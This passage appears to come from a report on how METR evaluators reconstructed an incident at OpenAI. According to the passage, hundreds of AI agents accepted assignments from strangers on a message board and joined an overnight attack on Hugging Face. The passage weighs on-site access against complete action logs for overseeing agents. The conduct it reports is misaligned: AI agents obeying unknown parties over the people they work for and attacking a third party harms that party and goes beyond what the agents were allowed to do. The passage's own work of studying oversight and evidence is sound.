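An evaluator on site can ask staff about things that logs don't record. At OpenAI, METR's team talked to nine researchers in some depth. One pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on a message board. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator on site can test the system the company uses, whereas a copy prepared for outsiders may be inaccurate or out of date.

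Being in the office is much less useful for watching agents at work. Hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between about 06:00 and noon UTC on 11 July, which was the middle of Friday night in San Francisco. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI would have been asleep. With complete logs, the evaluator could review the night's activity on Monday, and a second team could check that review later. The logs METR received had no timestamps for individual actions, so its team had to estimate the times from moments when an agent happened to look up the time.

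For reconstructing an incident like this one, complete logs are more useful than a place in the company's office. But an evaluator who is only sent the logs has to trust the company about what they include. METR's team could say how complete its evidence was because it had questioned the people who assembled the transcripts and could check them against a second record, the message board.
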